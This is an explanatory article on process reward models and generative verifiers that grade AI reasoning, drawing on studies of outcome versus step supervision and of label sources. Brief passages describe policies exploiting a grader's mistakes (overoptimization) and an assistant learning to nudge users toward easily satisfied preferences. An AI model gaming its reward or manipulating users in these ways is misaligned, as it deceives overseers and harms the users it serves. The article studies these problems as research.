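# Process Reward Models and Generative Verifiers as Graders of AI Reasoning

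## When a task needs a learned grader

Process reward models and generative verifiers are AI models that grade the reasoning of other AI models. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, such as a solution to a math problem. A generative verifier writes a critique of the solution in ordinary language and then gives a verdict. Developers train these graders for tasks where no program can check whether the work is right. They use the grades to pick the best of several answers and to decide which behaviors to reinforce during training.

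The *policy* is the model that produces the solutions. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A *verifier* is anything that judges a solution, from a short script that compares two numbers to a large language model. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy.

The simplest use of a verifier leaves the policy unchanged. In *best-of-N* sampling, the policy generates N solutions to a problem, the verifier scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If a policy solves a problem one time in ten, sixteen independent tries will include at least one correct solution about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), but the user benefits only if the verifier gives a correct solution the highest score.

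Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy attempts a problem several times, the verifier gives each rollout a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-reward rollouts become more probable. Then the adjusted policy tries more problems and the cycle repeats. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of such training, write the objective as

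$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D,\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[R(q,a)]$$

Here π stands for the policy, θ for its adjustable parameters, q for a problem from the training set D, a for an attempt at it, and R for the reward. Training searches for the parameters that make the average reward as high as possible. Correctness affects this objective only through R, so if R is high for bad work, the policy learns to produce bad work.

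Developers often discourage large changes to the policy by subtracting a multiple of the *KL divergence* from the reward. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the policy it started as. It is zero when both give every possible continuation the same probability, and it grows as the trained policy comes to favour text that the original would rarely have produced.

### A right answer from a wrong step

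A model is asked for the sum of the solutions of x² = 3x. It divides both sides by x, gets x = 3, and answers 3. Dividing by x is valid only if x is not zero, so this step loses the solution x = 0. The answer is still correct, because the two solutions, 0 and 3, add up to 3.

A verifier produces a *false positive* when it accepts a wrong solution or step, and a *false negative* when it rejects a correct one. Accepting the solution above is a false positive if the verifier's job is to grade reasoning, but not if its job is to grade answers.

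The difference matters once training starts. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm, takes a group of rollouts on one problem and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy attempts the equation four times. One attempt factors it correctly and answers 3, one divides by x and answers 3, and two get the sum wrong. A verifier that compares answers gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the attempt that lost a root as much as the one that factored correctly. If a later problem asks for the product of the solutions, dividing by x gives 3 instead of the correct answer, 0.

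In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Math* (2025), training that rewarded the solution process cut the incidence of "Miracle Steps", unexplained jumps to a correct result, by 71%.

### Why training depends on checking

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei makes a general claim about the dependence on graders, starting from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. People can also make a task trivial to check by preparing beforehand, for example by writing an answer key for a competition problem or a good set of test cases for a programming exercise.

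Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Verifiability here has five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise;
- the scores rank solutions by degree, beyond a bare pass or fail.

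The reasoning behind the law is that a neural network learns through many small updates. Fast, parallel checks allow more updates, and accurate checks with graded scores put more information into each update.

Wei's supporting evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weak because, as Wei also notes, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so few tasks that might count against the law entered the sample. "Proportional" is also imprecise, since nobody has defined units for either quantity. The mechanism is more persuasive, and it explains what a developer gains and loses by using a learned grader. Human experts are too slow and too few to mark every rollout by hand. A learned grader is fast, runs in parallel and can give graded scores, but it adds noise. This noise doesn't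 simply average out, because a policy in training can find and exploit the grader's mistakes, a problem researchers call overoptimization.

### Exact checkers and what they miss

An *exact checker* is a program whose verdict is correct by construction. The leading example in mathematics is Lean, a programming language in which people, and now AI models, write proofs that a computer can check line by line. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, says that it has a small trusted "kernel", which does the checking, and that others can export its proofs and check them independently. Because Lean has had bugs, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

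In Lean, a proof that lost the root this way would not compile. The rule for cancelling x from both sides requires a proof that x is not zero, and no such proof exists here.

A proof's length is not much of an obstacle to checking it either. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Hindustan Times reports that, a day after the announcement, the non-profit that develops Lean had run the checker on the proof and expressed "full confidence" in the result.

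Even in mathematics, the field best suited to exact checking, more than half of the papers in one large release needed some other kind of grading. On October 6, 2026, the AI company OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Although OpenAI had every reason to formalize what it could, only about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, by the count in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

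Someone also has to read the code that did come with the papers, because Lean checks that a proof proves the statement in the file, but not that this statement is the one the paper makes. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks fine and compiles, but is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a training program that only checked whether the code compiled would have given full reward.

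A mismatch between a formal proof and a written one can also go unnoticed in a famous result. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not match the written one, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

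Checking a statement is quick when Lean's standard library already has the necessary definitions, and slow when it does not. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of that statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have gone through the crucial ones carefully. Checking can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary machine ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

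Test suites are a looser counterpart for software. A program can automatically run the policy's code on prepared inputs and check the outputs. The result is exact only for those inputs, which is why Wei asks for test cases with "ample coverage". For much other work, nobody knows how to write a formal statement or a test. Yang and colleagues give the examples of creative writing, open-ended questions and the longer interactions of AI agents, where several different outcomes may be good.

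### Rules that match answers

Some tasks can be graded without Lean or a learned grader. If each training problem comes with a reference answer, a program can extract the policy's final answer and compare it with the reference using hand-written rules. These rules take almost no compute to run, and much of the recent progress in training models to reason has relied on them.

Rule-based checkers need short, simple answers, which real questions often lack. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, examined large collections of Chinese exam questions, from elementary school to university. Only 60.3% of the mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that rules could verify. For questions across many subjects, the share was 45.4%. Popular datasets had made rule-based checking look more widely applicable than it is. Reference answers average one word in GSM8K, a popular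 set of training problems for AI, but between 34 and 54 words in the paper's school mathematics test sets, depending on the level.

More careful rules can recognise some equivalent expressions, but they still miss many. A rule may fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or "3 hours" with "180 minutes". In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule sets on solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o to judge whether each answer truly matched. (On a sample of 200, its judgments agreed closely with those of two people.) Precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, was above 99%. Recall, the share of right answers that the rules accepted, averaged only 86%, and was 78% on one dataset, even though most of the datasets had been selected by their makers for easy checking. Recall also fell as the policy grew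 stronger, because stronger policies solve harder problems, whose answers come in more varied forms.

The 99% also needs careful interpretation because it measures agreement with the reference answer. A solution that divides by x and gets 3 counts as a success.

### What a learned verifier adds

A *learned verifier* is a model trained to judge solutions. The smallest change from a rule-based grader is to keep the reference answer and replace only the matching rules with a model. Su and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, to decide whether a final answer agrees with a reference written by an expert. They then used it as the reward in reinforcement learning and compared it with a rule-based reward. With 20,000 training problems, the policy trained with the rule scored 58.2% in mathematics, and the policy trained with the learned verifier scored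 63.4%. With 100,000 problems, the rule-trained policy had fallen to 51.7% after a peak of 63.1%, while the verifier-trained policy had risen to 65.0%.

That gap is large, but two features of the experiment favour the learned verifier. The rule was crude, since it only checked whether the policy's answer contained the reference text. The verifier was also trained on judgments from the same model that graded the final tests, so the winning policy had been trained against a grader similar to the final one. That model agreed well with GPT-4o, however, so the gap is unlikely to be entirely an artefact.

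Rules and learned verifiers also combine well. Huang and colleagues checked answers with rules first and sent only the rejected ones to a learned verifier. Recall rose by about three percentage points on average, and precision stayed above 98%. This setup also saves computation, since running a language model takes far more computation than applying a rule. But empty characters or garbled text in a response could make most of the learned verifiers accept wrong answers, a weakness the rules did not have.

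None of this helps with the lost root. The verifier that Su and colleagues trained is given only the last step of a solution, where the answer of 3 would match the reference. The verifier also doesn't help when there is no reference answer, as with a new proof or a research plan. The grader then has only the solution to go on, and Su and colleagues remark that the task becomes as hard as finding the first mistake in the solution.

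Three kinds of learned verifier are meant to do this harder job, and they grade the flawed solution to x² = 3x differently. An *outcome reward model* gives the whole solution one score, usually an estimate of the chance that the final answer is right. A good one might correctly give the flawed solution 0.95, because its final answer is right.

A process reward model returns a score for each step. Copying out the equation might score 0.99, and "divide both sides by x, so x = 3" might score 0.05. The last step, "the sum is 3", follows from the line before, but that line is faulty, so the people who design the labels must decide whether to count the last step as right, count it as wrong, or stop scoring at the first error.

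A generative verifier produces text. For this solution, it might write: "Dividing by x assumes that x is not 0, but x = 0 also satisfies the equation. The solutions are 0 and 3. Their sum is 3, so the final answer is correct, but the derivation is invalid." The verdict that follows depends on whether the developer asked it to judge the answer or the derivation. A person can check the critique against the algebra in a few seconds, but can't check a bare score of 0.05 this way. Generating a critique takes more computation than producing a single score, and the fault it describes may not be real. A critique that objected to the correct factoring, x(x − 3) = 0, could be worded just as confidently.

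## Deciding whether to grade the result or the steps

A developer can train a verifier to grade either the result of a solution or its steps. To train it on results, the developer labels each training solution right or wrong, usually by comparing its final answer with an answer key. To train it on steps, someone has to label each step.

Step labels hold more information than outcome labels. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 4, an outcome label shows only that the solution failed, and the verifier has to learn from many such failures which kinds of step cause them. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that it is worst on hard problems, where most attempts contain an error somewhere, so another "wrong" label adds little. A step label shows where the error is. It can also catch a solution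 that divides x² = 3x by x and loses the root x = 0, which an answer key would miss if the final answer were still correct.

Outcome labels take much less work to produce. The answer to a grade-school mathematics problem is one to four tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), while a worked solution takes hundreds, as Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) note in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Outcome labels also work where few people could grade the method. An engineer can measure the power consumption and area of a chip layout without being able to judge the decisions that led to it. Grading outcomes also avoids the need to define a step, which is harder than it sounds. Lightman and colleagues had to train the model that wrote their solutions to put one step on each line. Other researchers split solutions at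 blank lines or ask a language model to insert the breaks.

Uesato and colleagues add a safety argument for grading steps. An assistant trained to maximize users' reported satisfaction could learn to nudge them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people judge each action by itself, a later change in users' preferences doesn't raise that action's reward. Their experiments don't test this argument because they use math problems, which involve no user for the model to influence.

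### Right answers and sound reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether two kinds of training produce different reasoning. They trained a model with 70 billion parameters on the GSM8K problems in two ways. One version was given five worked solutions and otherwise learned only from its own attempts that reached the right answer. The other learned to imitate solutions written by people. Each version then attempted every test problem 96 times, and its most common answer was taken as its final answer, a method called majority voting. In further runs, a reward model weighted the votes. Human raters checked the reasoning behind a sample of the correct answers.

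| Policy learned from | Votes weighted by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | nothing | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | nothing | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two rows show similar results for final answers but very different results for reasoning. One solution from the answer-trained policy relied on the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" to reach the correct total of 12 face masks.

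The last two rows are too close to separate. Raters often disagreed, and the 4.4% could be anything from 0.6% to 8.3%, depending on whether one rater or both had to see the error. The process reward model also had only 1,560 labelled solutions and started from the outcome model's parameters. Another reason for the near-tie is that the outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps without any step labels. Its step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step seldom leads to a right answer.

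### More labels and harder problems

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and about 800,000 human step labels. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and tested only how well each verifier chose among them. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition questions, with 500 held back for testing. The process reward model scored each solution by multiplying its step probabilities, which gives its estimate of the probability that every step is correct.

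The process reward model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time when choosing among as many as 1,860 per problem. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, and the process model's lead over both widened as the number of solutions grew. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%, and estimates that matching that gain without step labels would take about eight times as much training compute.

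The methods were also compared on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the model could not have seen. The process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The outcome model's lead over majority voting came entirely from the AMC, a mathematics competition. It did worse than majority voting on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams.

But the outcome model was trained on roughly ten times as many solutions, and the process model on solutions picked for being convincing and wrong. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, using their large process model in place of human labellers. Step labels still produced better verifiers at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than labels from an answer key, because the large model could reject solutions that reached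 the right answer by bad reasoning. The answer key therefore explains part of the outcome model's disadvantage, and the rest came from outcome labels not showing where a solution goes wrong.

This also explains most of the disagreement with the earlier study. A few step labels give results similar to those from many outcome labels, and step labels give better results as their number grows. But both of Lightman's comparisons count final answers, so they show that step labels help a verifier find right answers, not how sound the reasoning in the chosen solutions was.

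### Beyond mathematics

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, asked whether the advantage holds in other subjects. They compared four verifiers built on the same base models: an outcome reward model, a process reward model, and a generative version of each. The generative outcome verifier judges the whole solution once, while the generative process verifier judges each step in turn and stops at the first one it rejects.

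In mathematics, with Lightman's human labels, the process reward model beat the outcome reward model, as earlier work had found. Both generative verifiers beat the reward models, with the outcome version slightly ahead of the process version. But on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, the generative outcome verifier came first, the two reward models roughly tied for second, and the generative process verifier came last. The pattern was the same with two other base models.

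The best-performing grader still reads the steps but doesn't have to give a verdict on each one. Lee and colleagues offer several reasons why requiring those verdicts hurts performance.

One factor is the length of the solution. Suppose a verifier passes a correct step 98% of the time, with independent errors, and rejects any solution with a failed step. It will pass about 90% of correct five-step solutions but only 55% of correct thirty-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove a related result: under certain assumptions, a process model's squared error (on a log scale) grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's stays bounded. The measurements only partly fit this. Across fields, the generative process verifier's advantage over majority voting shrank as solutions got longer (correlation −0.61), but the process reward model's advantage had almost no correlation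 with length (−0.06).

Policies also sometimes correct their own mistakes, but developers usually train process models on the assumption that everything after the first error is wrong. In a set of mathematics solutions with human step labels, 15.3% contained a wrong step and still reached the right answer. Process models judged these solutions especially badly, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. Averaging the step scores instead of taking the lowest made little difference on the benchmarks, which suggests that the scores themselves are the problem.

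This second explanation needs a caveat because the 15.3% includes any solution with a wrong step and a right answer. The solution that lost a root of x² = 3x would be included. Lee and colleagues count rejecting it as a mistake because they score verifiers on final answers. For a developer who wants sound derivations, some of those rejections are correct.

Label noise is another problem. Paying lawyers or doctors to mark every step is expensive, so a language model labeled the steps for the 14 fields. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped labels in the mathematics data, the process reward model was highly sensitive to these errors. The generative process verifier was less sensitive, so label noise doesn't explain why it ranked last.

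The researchers trace this to the training data. They had another model write practice critiques and kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. An outcome critique has to match one label, while a process critique has to match every label up to the first error. Critiques of long solutions therefore seldom passed the filter. The process verifier was left with 94,156 critiques, compared with 171,780 for the outcome verifier, and too few of them covered long solutions. Fields with a larger shift in length also showed smaller gains. But when the researchers improved the labels and loosened the filter, most of the shift remained and accuracy didn't improve, so nobody has yet confirmed the explanation by removing the shift.

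### Judging a proof one step at a time

Proofs ought to be the best case for step grading, since one invalid step makes a proof invalid. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) tested step grading on 429 competition proofs that experts had graded. A language model split each proof into steps, judged them one by one, and accepted the proof only if every step passed. The paper compared this method with asking the same model for a verdict on the whole proof.

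The step judge had higher precision than the whole-proof judge (89.4% compared with 73.6%), but lower recall (36.4% compared with 78.5%) and lower overall accuracy (85.1% compared with 89.1%). These figures imply that about 22 in every 100 proofs were correct. The whole-proof judge accepted about 17 of the correct proofs and 6 wrong ones, while the step judge accepted about 8 correct proofs and 1 wrong one.

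Mahdavi and colleagues blame the rule that every step must pass, and they note that another group had reported gains from a similar method. Their step judge was also an off-the-shelf model following a prompt, so the result is weak evidence about a verifier trained on good step labels. Whether the result counts as a failure depends on the use, since someone filtering proofs for publication might accept discarding nine more correct ones to avoid five wrong ones.

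### When outcome data are enough in theory

Experiments leave it unclear whether outcome labels lack the necessary information or whether current methods use them badly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, take up the question mathematically. In their model a solution has H steps. At step h the policy is in a situation s, takes an action a, and earns a hidden reward r*(s, a). Process data record every reward, while outcome data record only the total, R. Their method searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals:

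$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{\text{solutions}} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \Big)^2$$

The developer can then treat the fitted rewards as if they were step labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, for any policy π,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the gap between the policy's estimated and true average reward. On the right, n is the number of recorded solutions and |𝓡| is the number of candidate functions. The coverage term C(π) is the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some situation and how often the policy that produced the data did. The error shrinks with more data and grows only as a modest power of H, so step labels have no large statistical advantage in this setting.

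When different solutions pass through the same situation, a reward function fitted to their totals correctly ranks the openings that lead to it, even if the function overrates some steps and underrates others. Suppose two openings lead to the same situation, and either of two endings can follow. The fitted rewards must match the totals of all four combinations, so the error must be the same for both openings and can't change which one ranks higher.

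Different solutions from a language model share few situations, however, because each situation consists of all the text so far. Once two solutions differ, they never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models working token by token, coverage essentially becomes a ratio over whole solutions, which can be exponentially larger.

The theorem also assumes that a solution's total reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that even then, learning from outcome labels requires more data by a factor of H, the number of steps, and no algorithm can avoid this. If a solution counts only when every step succeeds, as with a proof, learning may take on the order of 2^H solutions, or about a million for twenty steps.

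The result also does not cover a policy that gathers its own data as it learns. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) find that outcome rewards often suffice there too. But they also construct a two-step problem in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters under outcome rewards, and only with the square of that number under step rewards.

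The theorem assumes that the recorded total is the true sum of the step rewards, which may be its most serious limitation for graders of reasoning. An answer key that gives full marks to the solution with the lost root violates this assumption, and collecting more of the same labels won't fix the problem.

### Which choice suits which task

| Task | What to grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable check of the result covers everything the user needs | The result | Labels are cheap, and final-answer accuracy is similar |
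| The reasoning matters in itself, as in teaching | The steps | An answer key passes bad reasoning |
| Solutions are short, step labels are accurate and grading must be fast | The steps, with a process reward model | It beat the outcome reward model in mathematics |
| Solutions are long, the policy often corrects itself, or subjects vary | The result, with a generative verifier | It came first across 14 fields, but took over 100 times as long per solution as a reward model in tests by Lee and colleagues |
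| Only noisy, machine-made step labels exist | The result | Process reward models are sensitive to label errors |
| Accepting a wrong proof costs far more than rejecting a right one | The steps, rejecting any proof with a failed step | Precision rises, at a heavy cost in recall |

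## Collecting step labels and training a step scorer

To grade steps, a developer splits the training solutions into steps, labels the steps, trains a model to predict the labels, and combines the model's step scores into one score for a whole solution. Labelling costs the most, and the choice of labels largely determines what the scorer measures.

Most developers split solutions at line breaks. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead let a step be any run of consecutive tokens. They aimed for about 16 pieces per solution and stopped dividing a piece once it was shorter than a sixteenth of the average solution. Their verifier did better than verifiers trained on steps with cleaner boundaries. The verifiers also differed in other ways, so the result shows only that clean boundaries aren't essential.

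### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues released their human labels as a public dataset, PRM800K. Annotators saw a problem, its final answer and a model's solution, and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. They weren't shown a worked solution, because it might have biased them towards one method. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, so a true statement can be negative if it is unreasonable in context.

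For the first 5% of the data, labelers rated several alternatives for each next step, and many solutions accumulated neutral steps without making progress. For the remaining 95%, labelers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. This takes about as much work as judging a whole solution without an answer key.

To qualify, annotators had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers also mixed test questions into the later work to identify annotators whose labeling had become less accurate. The final training set covers only 12,000 problems.

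To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed annotators solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that reached a wrong final answer. The verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each solution. In a smaller simulation, where a model replaced the annotators, this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful as random selection.

### Labels from an answer key

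Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with an answer key. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. A language model, the "completer", continues the solution from that step N times, and a program compares each final answer a_j with the correct answer a*. This gives a *Monte Carlo label*, which can be hard or soft:

$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

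If three of eight continuations reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. With only eight samples, the soft label is a rough estimate; its standard error is about 0.17.

Hard labels can mark a sound step as bad or a wrong step as good. If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from a sound step in a difficult problem, all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time, and the step will count as bad. If the completer still reaches the right answer 5% of the time after a wrong step, at least one of eight continuations will succeed 34% of the time, and the step will count as good. Sampling more continuations makes the first error less common but the second more common.

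This fits what Wang and colleagues found when they labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. The hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time with four continuations, but less often with more. The completer in that test had 70 billion parameters. The one used for the training data had only 7 billion, and that data included competition problems, so the training labels may well have a higher error rate.

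In the solution that divides x² = 3x by x, some continuations after the line "so x = 3" will write that the sum is 3. Others may notice the lost root, put 0 back, and also get 3. If all eight answer 3, the invalid step gets a label of 1 under both formulas, and running more continuations won't correct the label. If the problem had asked for the product of the solutions, continuations that missed the lost root would have answered 3 instead of 0, and the same step might have been labeled bad. A Monte Carlo label measures how likely a particular completer is to reach a particular answer from a step, which is different from whether the step is valid.

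A variant labels a step by how the success rate changes from the previous step. It would still pass the division by x, because the success rate doesn't fall after that step. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this variant for a programming task. In that study, researchers inspected 450 labels and corrected 46, about 10%. They started from the machine's labels, which probably made them more likely to agree.

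Labelling steps with continuations also takes a lot of compute. At eight continuations per step, a 16-step solution needs 128. Luo and colleagues reduce this number by using binary search to find the first error in a solution with a wrong answer. They start at the midpoint. If any continuation from there reaches the right answer, they treat the first half as correct and search the second half. Otherwise, they search the first half. They keep halving the remaining stretch until one step is left. A 16-step solution then needs four tests, or 32 continuations. In general, the number of continuations falls from kM to about k log₂ M, for k continuations per test and M steps.

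The full method, OmegaPRM, also stores every continuation in a tree and starts new searches from the stored ones, favouring those that started well but failed. With the same compute, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, 75 times the 200,000 produced by labelling every step. The search alone reduces the work only fourfold for a 16-step solution, so much of the gain presumably comes from reusing continuations.

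Luo and colleagues then used the verifier to weight votes among 64 solutions to each MATH problem. Accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 67.6% for a verifier trained on PRM800K's human labels and 67.2% for plain majority voting. The paper's headline improvement, from 51% to 69.4%, comes mostly from the voting. The comparison with human labels is also confounded because GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, so a verifier trained on them has to grade unfamiliar writing when another model produces the solutions. Wang and colleagues point out the same problem with a similar result of their own.

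### Labels from language models and formal tools

A language model can also label steps by reading them, as a person would. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model analyse each paragraph of a solution and stop at the first error. This method needs one reading instead of dozens of continuations, and no answer key. It can also catch the division by x, because the model checks the algebra.

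The reliability of these labels depends on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a process reward model for systems that search documents before they answer, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter model. On 50 sampled solutions, the researchers agreed with 84% of the step labels. They also had a leading language model audit the labels. Its agreement, corrected for chance (1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would give), was 0.82 for steps that state an answer but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps. *PRO-Step* attributes the low figure to the subjectivity of deciding whether a thought adds something useful, and notes that reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit. A grader of mathematical reasoning, however, mostly grades such steps.

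Formal tools could provide labels without this subjectivity. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of an ordinary written solution into Lean and labels the step correct if Lean accepts the translation. Lean would reject the division by x. Its check is exact, but it applies only to the translated code, so a faulty translation can give the original step the wrong label. In one of the paper's examples, a step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but it is labeled incorrect because the Lean code names the library theorem in a form that the installed version doesn't accept.

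Another approach starts with tasks that are already formal. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) describes FOVER, a system that takes its labels from Z3, a program that checks logical constraints, and Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean. Verifiers trained on logic problems and formal proofs also improved on ordinary mathematics and on questions in plain language.

*VeriBound* tries to explain this transfer from logical formulas to everyday prose with a theorem. The theorem limits a verifier's error on new tasks to its training error plus terms for the share of wrong labels, the distance between the old and new tasks, and how far training moved the verifier from its starting assumptions. The distance measure, total variation, reaches its maximum of 1 when the two kinds of task have no steps in common, as with formulas and prose. Since the error can't exceed 1 anyway, the theorem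 guarantees nothing about this transfer.

### How the sources compare

Zhang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team trained several verifiers from the same 7-billion-parameter model, using labels from different sources. They tested each verifier on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 score balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on correct ones. They also had each verifier choose one of eight solutions to a problem and counted how often the chosen solution had the right final answer.

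| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, data from Wang and colleagues | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, data from Zhang and colleagues | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model, on the same 860,000 solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because their verifiers differ only in their labelled training data. On olympiad-level problems, the verifier trained on human labels found the first error in 30% of flawed solutions and passed 86% of correct ones, compared with 12% and 54% for the second row's verifier. The human-labelled solutions came from another model, but there were far fewer of them and they covered only MATH problems, which makes that verifier's lead more impressive.

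The order of these sources is almost reversed in the last column, where every verifier did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Counting final answers favours a verifier that accepts solutions like the one with the lost root.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources with a *consensus filter*, which keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the language model agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A model trained on these scored well above one trained on the unfiltered Monte Carlo data on ProcessBench, and about the same as one trained on the language model's labels for the full set.

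The final 7-billion-parameter verifier, trained on filtered data, scored 73.5. In 259 flawed solutions to olympiad-level problems that still reached the right answer, it located the error 56% of the time, compared with 28% for the verifier trained on human labels and 1% for the one trained on Wang and colleagues' data. The improvement is surprising, because the filter should remove most solutions of this kind. Monte Carlo estimation labels the division by x "good", but a competent language model labels it "bad", so the filter drops the solution. The verifier probably learned to recognise such errors from solutions in which they led to a wrong answer.

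### Checking repeatedly without an answer key

The consensus filter still needs an answer key for its Monte Carlo half. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM* (first titled *Spark*), do without one by having a language model check each solution many times. The method has three stages:

1. A model with 14 billion parameters writes eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A 32-billion-parameter model checks each solution 16 times without seeing the answer, and a majority vote decides the label of each step.
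2. For each solution, the researchers keep one written check that matches the vote on every step. They train a 14-billion-parameter verifier to produce such checks, using about 63,000 examples.
3. The verifier's final verdict becomes the reward in reinforcement learning.

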